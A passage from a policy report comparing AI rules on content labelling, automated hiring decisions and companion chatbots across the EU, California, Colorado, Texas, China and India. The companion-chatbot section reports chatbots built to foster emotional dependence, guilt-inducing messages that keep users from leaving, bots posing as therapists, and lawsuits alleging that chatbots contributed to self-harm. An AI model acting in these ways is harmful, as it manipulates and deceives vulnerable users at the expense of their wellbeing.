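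The section for deployers mainly covers where to place labels, which must be noticeable at first exposure without a click. It includes three free, optional icons. In user tests, versions with an explicit word such as "modified" did better than symbols alone.

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed the code as an adequate way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign must prove to national authorities, case by case, that its own measures are good enough, which gives the voluntary code considerable force. Paul, Weiss concludes that the technology behind the marking duty is not yet adequate. The words "as far as technically feasible" protect a diligent provider from that problem, but they also make a breach harder to prove. An inspector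 can easily show that a file has no mark at all, but would need expert evidence to show that a fragile watermark should have been stronger.

#### Dates and fines

The Commission published its guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026. They are not binding, but national authorities will probably follow them. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking. Deployers got no extension, but nobody has to label deepfakes or articles published before August.

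Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

### California: hidden data now, platform display from 2027

California's AI Transparency Act dates from 2024 and took effect on 2 August 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two sets of amendments on 30 September, so descriptions written over the summer are out of date. The Act covers images, audio and video but not text.

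In its August form, the Act applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users, and it required providers to give users the option of a visible label. Amendment SB 1000 removed both features with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Any company that produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California must now embed a hidden disclosure, to the extent technically feasible. The disclosure must include the provider, the system and its version, the time and date, whether the system created or altered the content, and a unique identifier. The provider must also offer a free tool that reads these disclosures, or direct users to someone else's. Games without user-generated content are exempt, and assistive technologies for disabled people are exempt until 2029.

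The legislature explained in the bill that giving consumers conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust in both the content and the people it shows (bill text at CalMatters, 2026). A visible label that users could switch on or off would have produced such conflicts. But without that label, nobody has to tell Californian viewers that content is AI-generated until platforms take on their duties in January 2027, and suspicious viewers must find the right verification tool.

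From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must detect provenance data, show users what it indicates, let them inspect it and not knowingly strip it. Large file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services count as platforms too. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), which reproduces the other September amendment, confirms that platforms can ignore data that does not fit widely adopted specifications.

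California also tries to cover models that people run at home. From the same date, websites that offer AI models for download must not knowingly provide systems that lack the hidden disclosure, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The rule doesn't cover copies already downloaded. From 2028, camera and phone makers must ensure that their devices can record the origin of genuine photographs.

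If a provider knows that a customer has disabled the disclosure in a licensed system, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. The customer then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. If the customer does neither, the provider must report it to the attorney general. Providers do not have to search for such customers.

Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty. For providers, large platforms and device makers, each day in violation counts separately, but the statute does not apply this rule to sites that host models. Only the attorney general and city or county lawyers can sue for the penalties.

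### One picture from generator to feed

Suppose a man asks an online image generator for a realistic photograph of a fire that never happened at his city's main railway station. He downloads the picture and posts it on a large social network under his own name. The table shows who is liable at each step.

| Step | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| A store or website offers the generator | App store, if it fails to check labelling materials | Nobody under Article 50 | Model-hosting site, if it knowingly offers a non-compliant system (from January 2027) |
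| The generator produces the picture | Provider, for a missing visible or hidden label | Provider, for a missing machine-readable mark | Provider, for a missing hidden disclosure or verification tool |
| The man posts the picture | The man, if he does not declare it | Nobody, because he is acting privately | Nobody under the Act |
| The network shows it to others | Platform, for failing to check the file or add a notice | Nobody under Article 50 | Platform, for failing to detect, display or preserve the data (from January 2027) |

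If the picture arrives intact, a Chinese viewer should see one notice in the picture and another from the platform. From January, a Californian viewer should see the platform's notice. A viewer in the EU may see none, even though the file contains two kinds of mark and everyone has obeyed Article 50. The AI Act does not cover hosting services, and Mishcon de Reya notes that the guidelines only "strongly encourage" them to preserve marks and help people detect synthetic content. The Digital Services Act, the EU's platform law, requires the very largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists deepfake labels among the possible measures. A local news site that generated the same picture to illustrate a story would be a deployer and would have to label it.

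If the man posts a cropped screenshot, the picture loses its metadata and the visible Chinese label in the corner. He breaks Chinese law if he cropped out the label to deceive people, and again if he does not declare that the picture is AI-generated. The network must add a "suspected" notice only if it detects other traces of AI. Under the EU's code, the watermark may have survived, and the provider's detector could then identify the picture, but Article 50 does not require the network to run the detector. In California, the network would have to act on a surviving watermark only if the watermark met a widely adopted specification.

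If he had made the picture on his own computer with a model that adds no mark, the Chinese platform would again have to rely on his honesty or its own detection software. The picture would appear without a notice under the EU and Californian rules.

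## The case for duties on organisations that use AI in decisions: the European Union and US states

Marks and labels help people judge content they can see, but an output rule has nothing to correct in a rejection letter that looks lawful. Legislators concerned about refused loans and jobs therefore regulate how those decisions are made. The European Union and several US states have done so, although the EU has since postponed its rules and Colorado has repealed the most demanding part of its own.

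### Why regulate the process

Suppose an employer's software screens 10,000 equally qualified applicants, half of them women, and passes 20% of the men and 16% of the women to interview. At the men's rate, 200 more women would have been interviewed. All 4,200 rejected women receive the same letter, and none of them can show that she would have been one of those 200.

The employer can find the fault by comparing the two rates. The provider is often even better placed, because it may see results from many customers and can correct the software for all of them at once. If nobody corrects the fault, a job-seeker may meet it at every company that bought the product. Duties to test, monitor and keep records require the organisations that hold the evidence to examine it.

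Anti-discrimination law already forbids much of this, and India's guidelines rely on older laws of that kind. Supporters of deployment duties answer that an applicant cannot use those laws if she does not know that software ranked her. A duty to tell her gives her a reason to ask questions, and a duty to keep logs gives a court records to examine.

Screening software is also easier to test than a chatbot because it has a single task, which Wang, Selbst and colleagues found generative AI lacks. Even so, an employer learns how well the people it hired perform, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. It can therefore compare selection rates more easily than it can count mistakes.

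### The EU's high-risk regime

The AI Act applies its heaviest duties to *high-risk* systems. These include AI for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, public benefits and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. A provider can claim that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task, but must document that judgement before sale. Systems that profile people, such as tools that rank job applicants, cannot use this exception.

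Most of the duties fall on the provider. It must run a risk-management process to identify and reduce foreseeable harms to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test the system against measures chosen in advance. It must check its training data for gaps and bias and write technical documentation. The system must log events automatically and let a person understand, override or stop it. For most listed uses, the provider then assesses for itself whether the system meets these requirements. Only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor. After sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents.

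A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. It must also watch for problems, tell the provider about them, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. People have a right to know when a deployer uses a listed system to make or help make decisions about them. If a decision affects them significantly, they can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

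Some deployers must also complete a *fundamental-rights impact assessment* before first use. The assessment describes whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. The deployer sends the results to the national authority. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer does not have to complete one.

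To test for bias, a company may need to know applicants' ethnicity or health, information that EU data protection law normally bars it from using. The AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose under strict safeguards. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended that permission to deployers and to other AI systems.

### Why the EU postponed the regime

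The same regulation, which also introduced the ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent, postponed the high-risk duties. The start date for the listed uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council attribute the postponement to two delays. One was in technical standards, which turn a legal phrase such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" into tests that an engineer can run. A provider that follows the official standards can presume that it complies. Without them, each provider would have had to work out how to comply without knowing whether the authorities would agree. The other delay was in setting up the national authorities and the system for assessing products. Because these delays would raise costs, the legislators concluded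 that keeping the original date was not justified.

The legislators kept the duties but relaxed some of the surrounding rules. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it to a sufficient level. All small and medium-sized providers can use a simplified quality-management system, which the original Act allowed only for the smallest companies.

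The delay also lets more systems qualify for an exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. Under the preamble, the relevant date is when the provider sold the first unit of that type and model. Hiring software that reaches the market before December 2027 can therefore remain exempt until such a change. Providers update software often, so many products will lose the exemption, but providers and regulators may disagree about which updates are significant.

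### Colorado's two acts

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law of this kind in May 2024. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite reservations, and critics soon called for changes. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) recounts two failed attempts at reform, the second of which ended in a last-minute postponement to 30 June 2026. The 2024 duties never took effect because the Colorado General Assembly replaced the act before that date with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which Polis signed on 14 May and which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

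Both acts cover decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and essential government services. Both use the word "developer" for the provider.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent discrimination | Reasonable care, by provider and deployer | Dropped; existing anti-discrimination law still applies |
| Risk-management programme | Deployer | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Deployer, at least once a year | Dropped |
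| Report discrimination to the Attorney General | Within 90 days of discovery | Dropped |
| Documentation for deployers | Purpose, training data, known risks, evaluation | Kept in shorter form |
| Notice that AI is involved | Before the decision | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a bad outcome | Principal reasons and the AI's contribution | The decision and the AI's role, within 30 days; more on request |
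| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Kept, but not for opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

The dropped duties would have applied to a company even if nobody complained. Most of the deployer's remaining duties apply only after a person has lost something, and correction and review happen only if that person asks.

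The new act is also narrower. Holland & Knight (2026) note that it gives special treatment to health-care organisations, insurers, creditors, schools and regulated medical devices. The act excludes chatbots that give information or answer questions, if nobody sells or sets them up for the decisions the act covers and their usage policies forbid that use.

The legislature did strengthen one part of the law. If someone sues for discrimination under existing state law, a court must divide the fault between provider and deployer according to what each did. A contract clause that makes one of them pay for the other's discrimination is void, so a small employer does not have to accept a large software company's standard terms on that point.

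Only the Attorney General can enforce the act's own duties. Until 2030, the office must first give a company 60 days to fix any breach the office considers fixable, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the act in its first budget year, assuming the work needs two-fifths of a full-time post. With so few staff, the office will probably depend on complaints to find breaches. From January 2028, it must report each year how many cases it brought and how many companies did not fix a breach when given the chance.

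### The lawsuit and the federal campaign

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so the order set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

The first case came from Colorado, where xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Attorney General Philip Weiser on 9 April 2026 to block the state's 2024 act. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), xAI claimed that the act compels and burdens speech, regulates business outside Colorado, is too vague, and denies people equal protection. The equal protection claim relied on the act's exemption for discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

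The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law under the order, according to the National Law Review. The department argued that a company liable for unequal results would adjust its software by race and sex until the results matched, and that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance", according to the complaint reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

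The lawsuit probably had little effect on the text of the new act. Polis began the reform process in October 2025, before the federal order, and his working group published its replacement draft in March 2026, before xAI sued. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes a draft that already centred on notices, records and rules from the Attorney General. Business opposition and the governor's own doubts explain the change better, although the federal threat may have made the act easier to pass.

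The lawsuit had a much clearer effect on enforcement. On 27 April, at the request of both sides, the court ordered Weiser not to enforce the 2024 act, or any replacement that the legislature passed in that session. The order also bars investigations, and it covers every violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a request from xAI for an injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to file that request, and had not filed it by mid-November. The Attorney General must adopt the rules by 1 January 2027. If they are adopted that day, xAI will have until 29 January to file, and the court will then need time to decide. Colorado's new duties will therefore begin on 1 January with nobody able to enforce them, and the state will be unable to penalise breaches from the first weeks later unless the court changes its order.

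xAI will also have to rewrite its case. The new act contains neither the reasonable-care duty nor the diversity exemption, so the federal argument about demographic calibration has lost most of its target. A challenge could still argue that the notices compel speech.

The campaign continued after the repeal. In July, a federal proposal on state AI laws still singled out Colorado's 2024 ban on algorithmic discrimination (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In August, the Justice Department backed xAI against a Minnesota ban on AI "nudification". The court refused an injunction and xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

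### California and Texas

California's rules for automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. They were issued under the state's privacy law, so they bind only the businesses it covers, broadly those with large revenues or data on many Californians. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the thresholds in Colorado and California as vastly different. Colorado's act applies when software "materially influences" a decision, even as one factor among several. California's rules apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer can avoid them by having a person who understands the software's output weigh it against other information, with authority to reach a different result.

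For the decisions they cover, California's rules demand more than Colorado's new act. The business must give notice before using the system and explain on request how the system reached its result. In many cases it must also let people opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a human. In hiring, it need not offer an opt-out if the tool works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. Businesses must also assess the risks of such processing to people's privacy, a kind of duty that Colorado dropped.

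The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. Private employers need not assess their software or tell applicants about it. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act, after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The act is a conduct rule that costs a company with no intent to discriminate almost nothing. It would not help the 200 women in the earlier example, because their employer never meant to exclude them.

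### One rejected applicant

A woman in Denver applies for a job as a warehouse supervisor. Software ranks the 300 applicants, and a recruiter interviews the top 20. She ranks 212th for two reasons. The software misread her CV and wrongly recorded that she has no forklift licence. It also marks people down for gaps in employment, and she took six years off to raise children. More women than men have such gaps, so this second fault disadvantages women as a group.

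Under the 2024 act, the employer would have had to assess the software before using it and review it every year. A careful assessment would have compared how men and women fared. If the provider or the employer had discovered that the software discriminated, it would have had to tell the Attorney General within 90 days, so the state might have found out about the penalty for career gaps even if the applicant had done nothing. She would also have received the principal reasons for her rejection, a chance to correct the record about her licence and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a person.

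Under the 2026 act, a prominent link on the careers page can serve as the notice. Within 30 days of rejecting the applicant, the employer must describe the decision and the part the software played, and tell her how to request more information. She can then learn the software's name and the categories and sources of personal data it used, and correct the data about her licence. She can also ask for a review by a trained person who looks at primary evidence, such as her CV, and does not simply defer to the ranking. The employer must provide that review only as far as is commercially reasonable, and the act does not require it to hold the job open in the meantime.

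The penalty for career gaps is much harder for her to find, because a notice that the software used her "employment history" would not tell her that the gap counted against her. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the state's draft rules, argues that people need the specific grounds of a decision before they can challenge it. The draft goes further than the act, and Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that it spells out what an employer must tell a rejected applicant and who may carry out the review. But even a successful review would correct only her case. The software would keep marking down other women, and nobody would have to compare their results with men's. She could still sue under the state's anti-discrimination law if she suspected the pattern.

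Now suppose she applies in Lyon in 2028. The provider must have examined its training data for bias and tested the software, which gives it a good chance of noticing the career-gap problem before any employer buys the product. The employer must tell her that it uses the software, keep the logs and assign a competent person to oversee the software. It does not need a fundamental-rights impact assessment, because it is an ordinary private company. She can ask for an explanation and complain to the national authority. She can have the error about her licence corrected under EU data protection law, which also gives her a right to human intervention if no person took part in the decision. But if the provider first sold that version of the software before 2 December 2027 and has not significantly changed its design, the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply.

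### Cost and vagueness

Businesses object to the timing as well as the expense. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado will finish its rules only shortly before they take effect and has published no estimate of what they will cost. The Attorney General's office has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but the Chamber replies that this promise doesn't define those words or bind the office later. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, or else a grace period or staged start dates.

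EU legislators postponed the EU's own duties for much the same reason, which supports the complaint about timing but does not show that the duties are mistaken. In Colorado, the risk to companies is also smaller than the Chamber suggests, because the court's order, unlike the promise, binds the Attorney General for the first weeks of 2027. After that, most first offenders will have 60 days to fix their violations.

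The objection that the 2024 act was vague is harder to answer. The act did not define how much care was reasonable, and xAI claims that this kind of uncertainty makes a law unconstitutional. Defenders can reply that courts have applied the reasonable care standard to accidents for more than a century. The act also presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it completed the listed assessments and notices.

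A numerical threshold would also have problems. Under a rule of thumb that US employment regulators adopted in 1978, a hiring test deserves scrutiny if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The software that passed 20% of men and 16% of women is exactly at four-fifths, so the rule would not flag it, even though the gap would deprive 200 women of an interview. Legislators can choose a precise threshold that misses some real harm or a flexible standard that leaves careful companies unsure whether they comply.

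The Colorado repeal did not remove the vagueness either. Companies must now work out when software "materially influences" a decision, and the Chamber objects that the draft rules presume such influence too readily. Applicants must guess what "commercially reasonable" means, and that uncertainty favours the employer. The consumer-privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other organisations asked for stronger rules at the October hearing.

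The Justice Department's argument about demographic calibration has some merit where a factor predicts performance but also disadvantages a group. The 2024 act did not settle what a company should do in that case, and its diversity exemption made the question more contentious. Many faults are simpler. For example, if career gaps do not predict how well someone runs a warehouse, the provider can remove the penalty for them without looking at any applicant's sex.

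It is also unclear that Colorado kept the duties that take less work. In the example with 10,000 applicants, the employer rejects 8,200 people. If one in twenty asks for a human review and each review takes half an hour, the employer spends 205 hours on reviews and may still never discover that the software treats women worse. Comparing the selection rates of men and women would take far less time. A full impact assessment involves much more than that comparison, and for an employer with thirty applicants a year it would take more time than the occasional review. For large employers and their providers, the legislature may have dropped the duty that uncovers the most harm per hour of work.

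## The case for duties on how chatbots treat people: China, US states and the gap in India

Hiring software makes a decision that a rejected applicant can ask about, but a companion chatbot may harm a user over months of conversation without making any decision that could be appealed. Lawmakers who want to prevent that harm have to regulate how the chatbot treats people throughout. China adopted national rules of this kind in 2026. Several US states have narrower rules, and India has none.

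### Why regulate the conversation

Suppose a retired man whose wife has died talks to a companion service for three hours every evening. The software asks about his day and mentions his wife by name. When he says good night, it replies that the evenings are long without him. After eight months he has left his chess club and rarely phones his daughter. An inspector could read every message and find none to take down. A label saying that he is talking to software would give him no new information, because he has known that since the first evening.

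*China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, an analysis in the US law and policy journal Just Security, argues that a product can do harm because a company designed it to create emotional dependence, even if it never mentions self-harm and always discloses that it is a machine. The company controls the features that can create this dependence, such as how much the software stores about users, how readily it agrees with them and how it responds when they try to leave.

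The Chinese scholar Xin Yanyan says in an interview, *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026), that people who trust a chatbot disclose more about themselves. The software can then tailor its replies more closely, which encourages further disclosure. Xin also cites foreign research in which chatbots prolonged conversations by sending messages that made users feel guilty when they tried to leave.

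But the same features also comfort people. Just Security concedes that what harmlessly comforts one person can make another dependent, and that regulators will struggle to tell the two cases apart.

### Evidence on dependence

In a 2025 survey of over 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center, more than one in five said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The survey recorded their answers at only one moment, so it cannot show whether chatbots drew them away from other people.

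The same problem affects a study of Chinese university students that SiliconANGLE (2025) reports. In it, 45.8% of students had used a chatbot in the previous 30 days, and those students had significantly higher levels of depression than the rest. Chatbots may have made some of them depressed, but depressed students may also be more likely to turn to chatbots, or loneliness may lead to both.

A randomized experiment can separate these explanations. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, came closest in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups that used ChatGPT for four weeks. The groups differed in whether they used text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and in whether their conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier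 than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less dependent. Because the researchers assigned the type of conversation at random, this result is causal evidence against the idea that intimate subjects produce dependence.

More worryingly, people who used the chatbot longest each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. But participants chose how long to use it, so this is a correlation too. Nobody in the trial went without a chatbot, and average use was only about five minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about a man who talks to one for three hours every evening.

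There is also some evidence that chatbots help. Just Security cites a study in the medical journal JAMA in which nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had used chatbots for mental health advice, and 91.7% of those users found it helpful. It also cites research in which even brief exchanges eased loneliness, especially among the most isolated older adults, so the widower may well have felt better in his first weeks.

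Lawmakers therefore have reasonable grounds to treat dependence as a risk for heavy users, but any threshold of hours they write into law would be a guess, because no study here identifies the point at which dependence begins.

### China's Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures* on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated all 32 articles of the final text in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

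The Measures apply to services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide the public in China with continuing emotional interaction, including care, companionship and support. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research fall outside the rules unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. The Measures could therefore cover a study tool that a teenager comes to confide in. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the Measures probably do not apply to providers based abroad (*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

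Descriptions from early 2026 are often out of date, because they rely on the draft of December 2025. The table compares the final text with the translation of the draft in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Human-like AI that provides emotional interaction | Only continuing emotional interaction, with listed exclusions |
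| Monitoring | Assess users' emotions and how dependent they are | Identify safety risks to users, and act on signs of dependence |
| Talk of suicide | A human operator takes over the conversation | The provider offers help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Older users | No imitation of the user's relatives | Guidance on healthy use and warnings about risks |
| Training on users' chats | Separate consent needed for interaction data | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information |

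#### Dependence, reminders and exits

Article 8 forbids providers from pandering to users so excessively that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. City-Yuwa's translation seems to require all of these elements, so an inspector would have to show pandering, dependence or addiction, and damage. Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. It is easier to enforce because a company's own product targets could prove a breach without evidence about any particular user.

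The remaining duties are more mechanical. Providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI and remind them of their usage time after every two hours of continuous use. In the full text, this reminder applies to all users, though Latham & Watkins' summary limits it to those who show signs of dependence. Providers must also show dependent users a pop-up or similar notice that the content comes from an AI. When a user asks to leave by voice, keyword or click, the service must stop and may not prolong the conversation.

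In China, the widower would see one reminder each evening. If he split the same three hours into 90 minutes at lunch and 90 minutes at night, neither session would last two hours, so he might see a reminder only if the provider had noticed that he was becoming dependent.

#### Crisis intervention and minors

If a user shows extreme emotional swings, the software must respond with calming messages and encourage the person to seek help. If the provider finds clear signs of suicide, self-harm, another threat to life or serious financial loss, it must step in to help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Users must therefore give their age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact when they register.

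Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent to use other companion services. Providers must identify minors and switch them to a special mode with time limits and periodic reminders of the real world. This mode must also let guardians receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. These duties fit an older Chinese policy of limiting children's time on video games and the internet.

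#### Security assessments and penalties

A provider must carry out a safety assessment itself before it launches a companion service or adds companion features, after a major technical change, and on reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It sends the assessment report to the provincial internet regulator, which reviews reports every year and can order a new assessment or inspect the premises. App stores must check the assessment before listing an app.

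The report covers crisis handling, training data, users' ages and time on the service, protections for minors and older people, and complaints. Just Security points out that it has no separate heading for emotional dependence, the risk that distinguishes these rules from earlier ones. A regulator would have to infer dependence from hours of use.

The fines are small. Regulators can fine a provider up to 100,000 yuan for refusing to correct a breach, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for a breach that harms someone's life or health. They can also order the provider to stop registering new users or to close the service, which matters far more to a large company.

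#### What the companies did

China's largest AI companies responded by withdrawing features. ByteDance's Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen had about 166 million. Around 15 July, with about ten days' notice, both shut down the personas that users had built. Tencent's Yuanbao had already done so on 30 June. Just Security reports that some people lost companions modelled on dead relatives, while some parents of young children were relieved. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, where only four characters, all tutors, remained available to minors.

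This shows that a conduct rule can change products quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that users are better off. The companies removed the features most obviously built for companionship and left general-purpose assistants as they were, although people confide in those too. Smaller companion apps kept running, and users may have moved to them.

Part of the reason is that "continuing emotional interaction" is hard to define. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (2026), Singer and Sheehan describe a test that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed while the rules were still in draft. A dialogue would count as emotional if it met two of three conditions: the system is actively recognising emotions, the results affect its answers, and it uses a structured empathetic style. Because the test would regulate behaviour rather than a type of product, it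 could cover a general assistant for part of a conversation. The Chinese scholars Dong and Wang also find the definitions unclear in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026). They want the rules to consider users' mental state, not just age, when deciding who is vulnerable.

### Companion laws in US states

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since early 2026, is the best-known American law on companion chatbots. New York's law took effect in November 2025. The table shows the duties as Just Security, Geopolitechs, and Singer and Sheehan describe them.

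| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on fostering dependence | Yes, for all users | No | No |
| Notice that the user is talking to an AI | All users | When a reasonable person might think otherwise | All users, repeated every few hours |
| Reminder to take a break | All users, every two hours | Known minors, every three hours | None |
| Suicide and self-harm | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Protocol to prevent such content and refer users to help | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services |
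| Check before launch | Safety assessment | None | None |

California also requires safeguards against sexually explicit material for minors. Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225, which both take effect on 1 January 2027, come closer to regulating dependence. They restrict manipulative tactics aimed at minors, such as reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment. A chatbot that told a 15-year-old how long the evenings were without her might breach them, but the same message to the widower would not, because he is an adult.

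California's rules on self-harm rely on company transparency and the threat of lawsuits, since users can sue for damages. Singer and Sheehan think this gives companies more freedom to choose their own safeguards than they have in China, which prescribes the measures and has regulators enforce them. They note that neither model has yet been tested at scale, and suggest that liability may work best for continuing harms to individuals and technical rules for larger threats. The widower's case fits neither category neatly, because the harm to him is individual and continuing, but he has no complaint and does not want to sue.

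### Consumer protection and product liability

Governments can also act without a law on companion chatbots. Every US state bans unfair or deceptive business practices, including by chatbot companies. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), some of Character.AI's chatbots presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. An attorney general can treat that as deception under state law without defining emotional dependence.

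Federal action has been slower. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children. The orders were for a study and do not accuse the companies of breaking the law. Just Security reports that by the summer of 2026 the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

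The states have been more active. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, and that many of the claims resemble those Meta settled with the states in August.

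Families are also suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT drove people to self-harm and, in some cases, suicide, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. By 1 December, a San Francisco court had 33 of these lawsuits in a coordinated group, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families still have to establish that a developer is legally responsible for what its chatbot did and prove that the chatbot contributed to each death. Companies may also argue that the chatbot's words are protected speech.

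#### Character.AI

Character.AI was the first companion chatbot company to face a widely publicized suit of this kind from a bereaved family. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming a romantic and sexual relationship with one of its characters, and his mother sued. The company settled that case and several others early in 2026, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The settlements resolved the families' claims but set no precedent for other families, because no court ruled on whether the chatbot was a defective product.

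The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. On 2 December it announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, had won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

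Bankruptcy weakens the liability route, because a bankrupt company may be unable to pay the people it harmed. A buyer may also drop safeguards that the company adopted voluntarily. Character.AI had restricted some features for minors, but the Illinois Attorney General says the states considered these limits incomplete and feared a buyer would reverse them. A statutory duty would also bind a new owner.

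#### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if nobody was negligent. Injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the injured person.

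These rules would help a family in Europe with a claim like those in San Francisco, because the company would hold most of the evidence. They would do little for the widower, because giving up chess and phoning his daughter less often are not medical conditions. He would have no claim unless a doctor diagnosed a psychological injury.

### The gap in India

India's February 2026 rules mostly leave out text, and the widower's messages are lawful, so the rules do not protect him.

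The Indian newspaper The Hindu published an editorial on this gap at the end of December 2025, shortly after China published its draft. According to the summary in Vision IAS's *Model conduct* (2025), the editorial said that India has no consumer safety regime for AI that sets out a duty of care, and that its approach is less intrusive than China's but incomplete, particularly on psychological harm.

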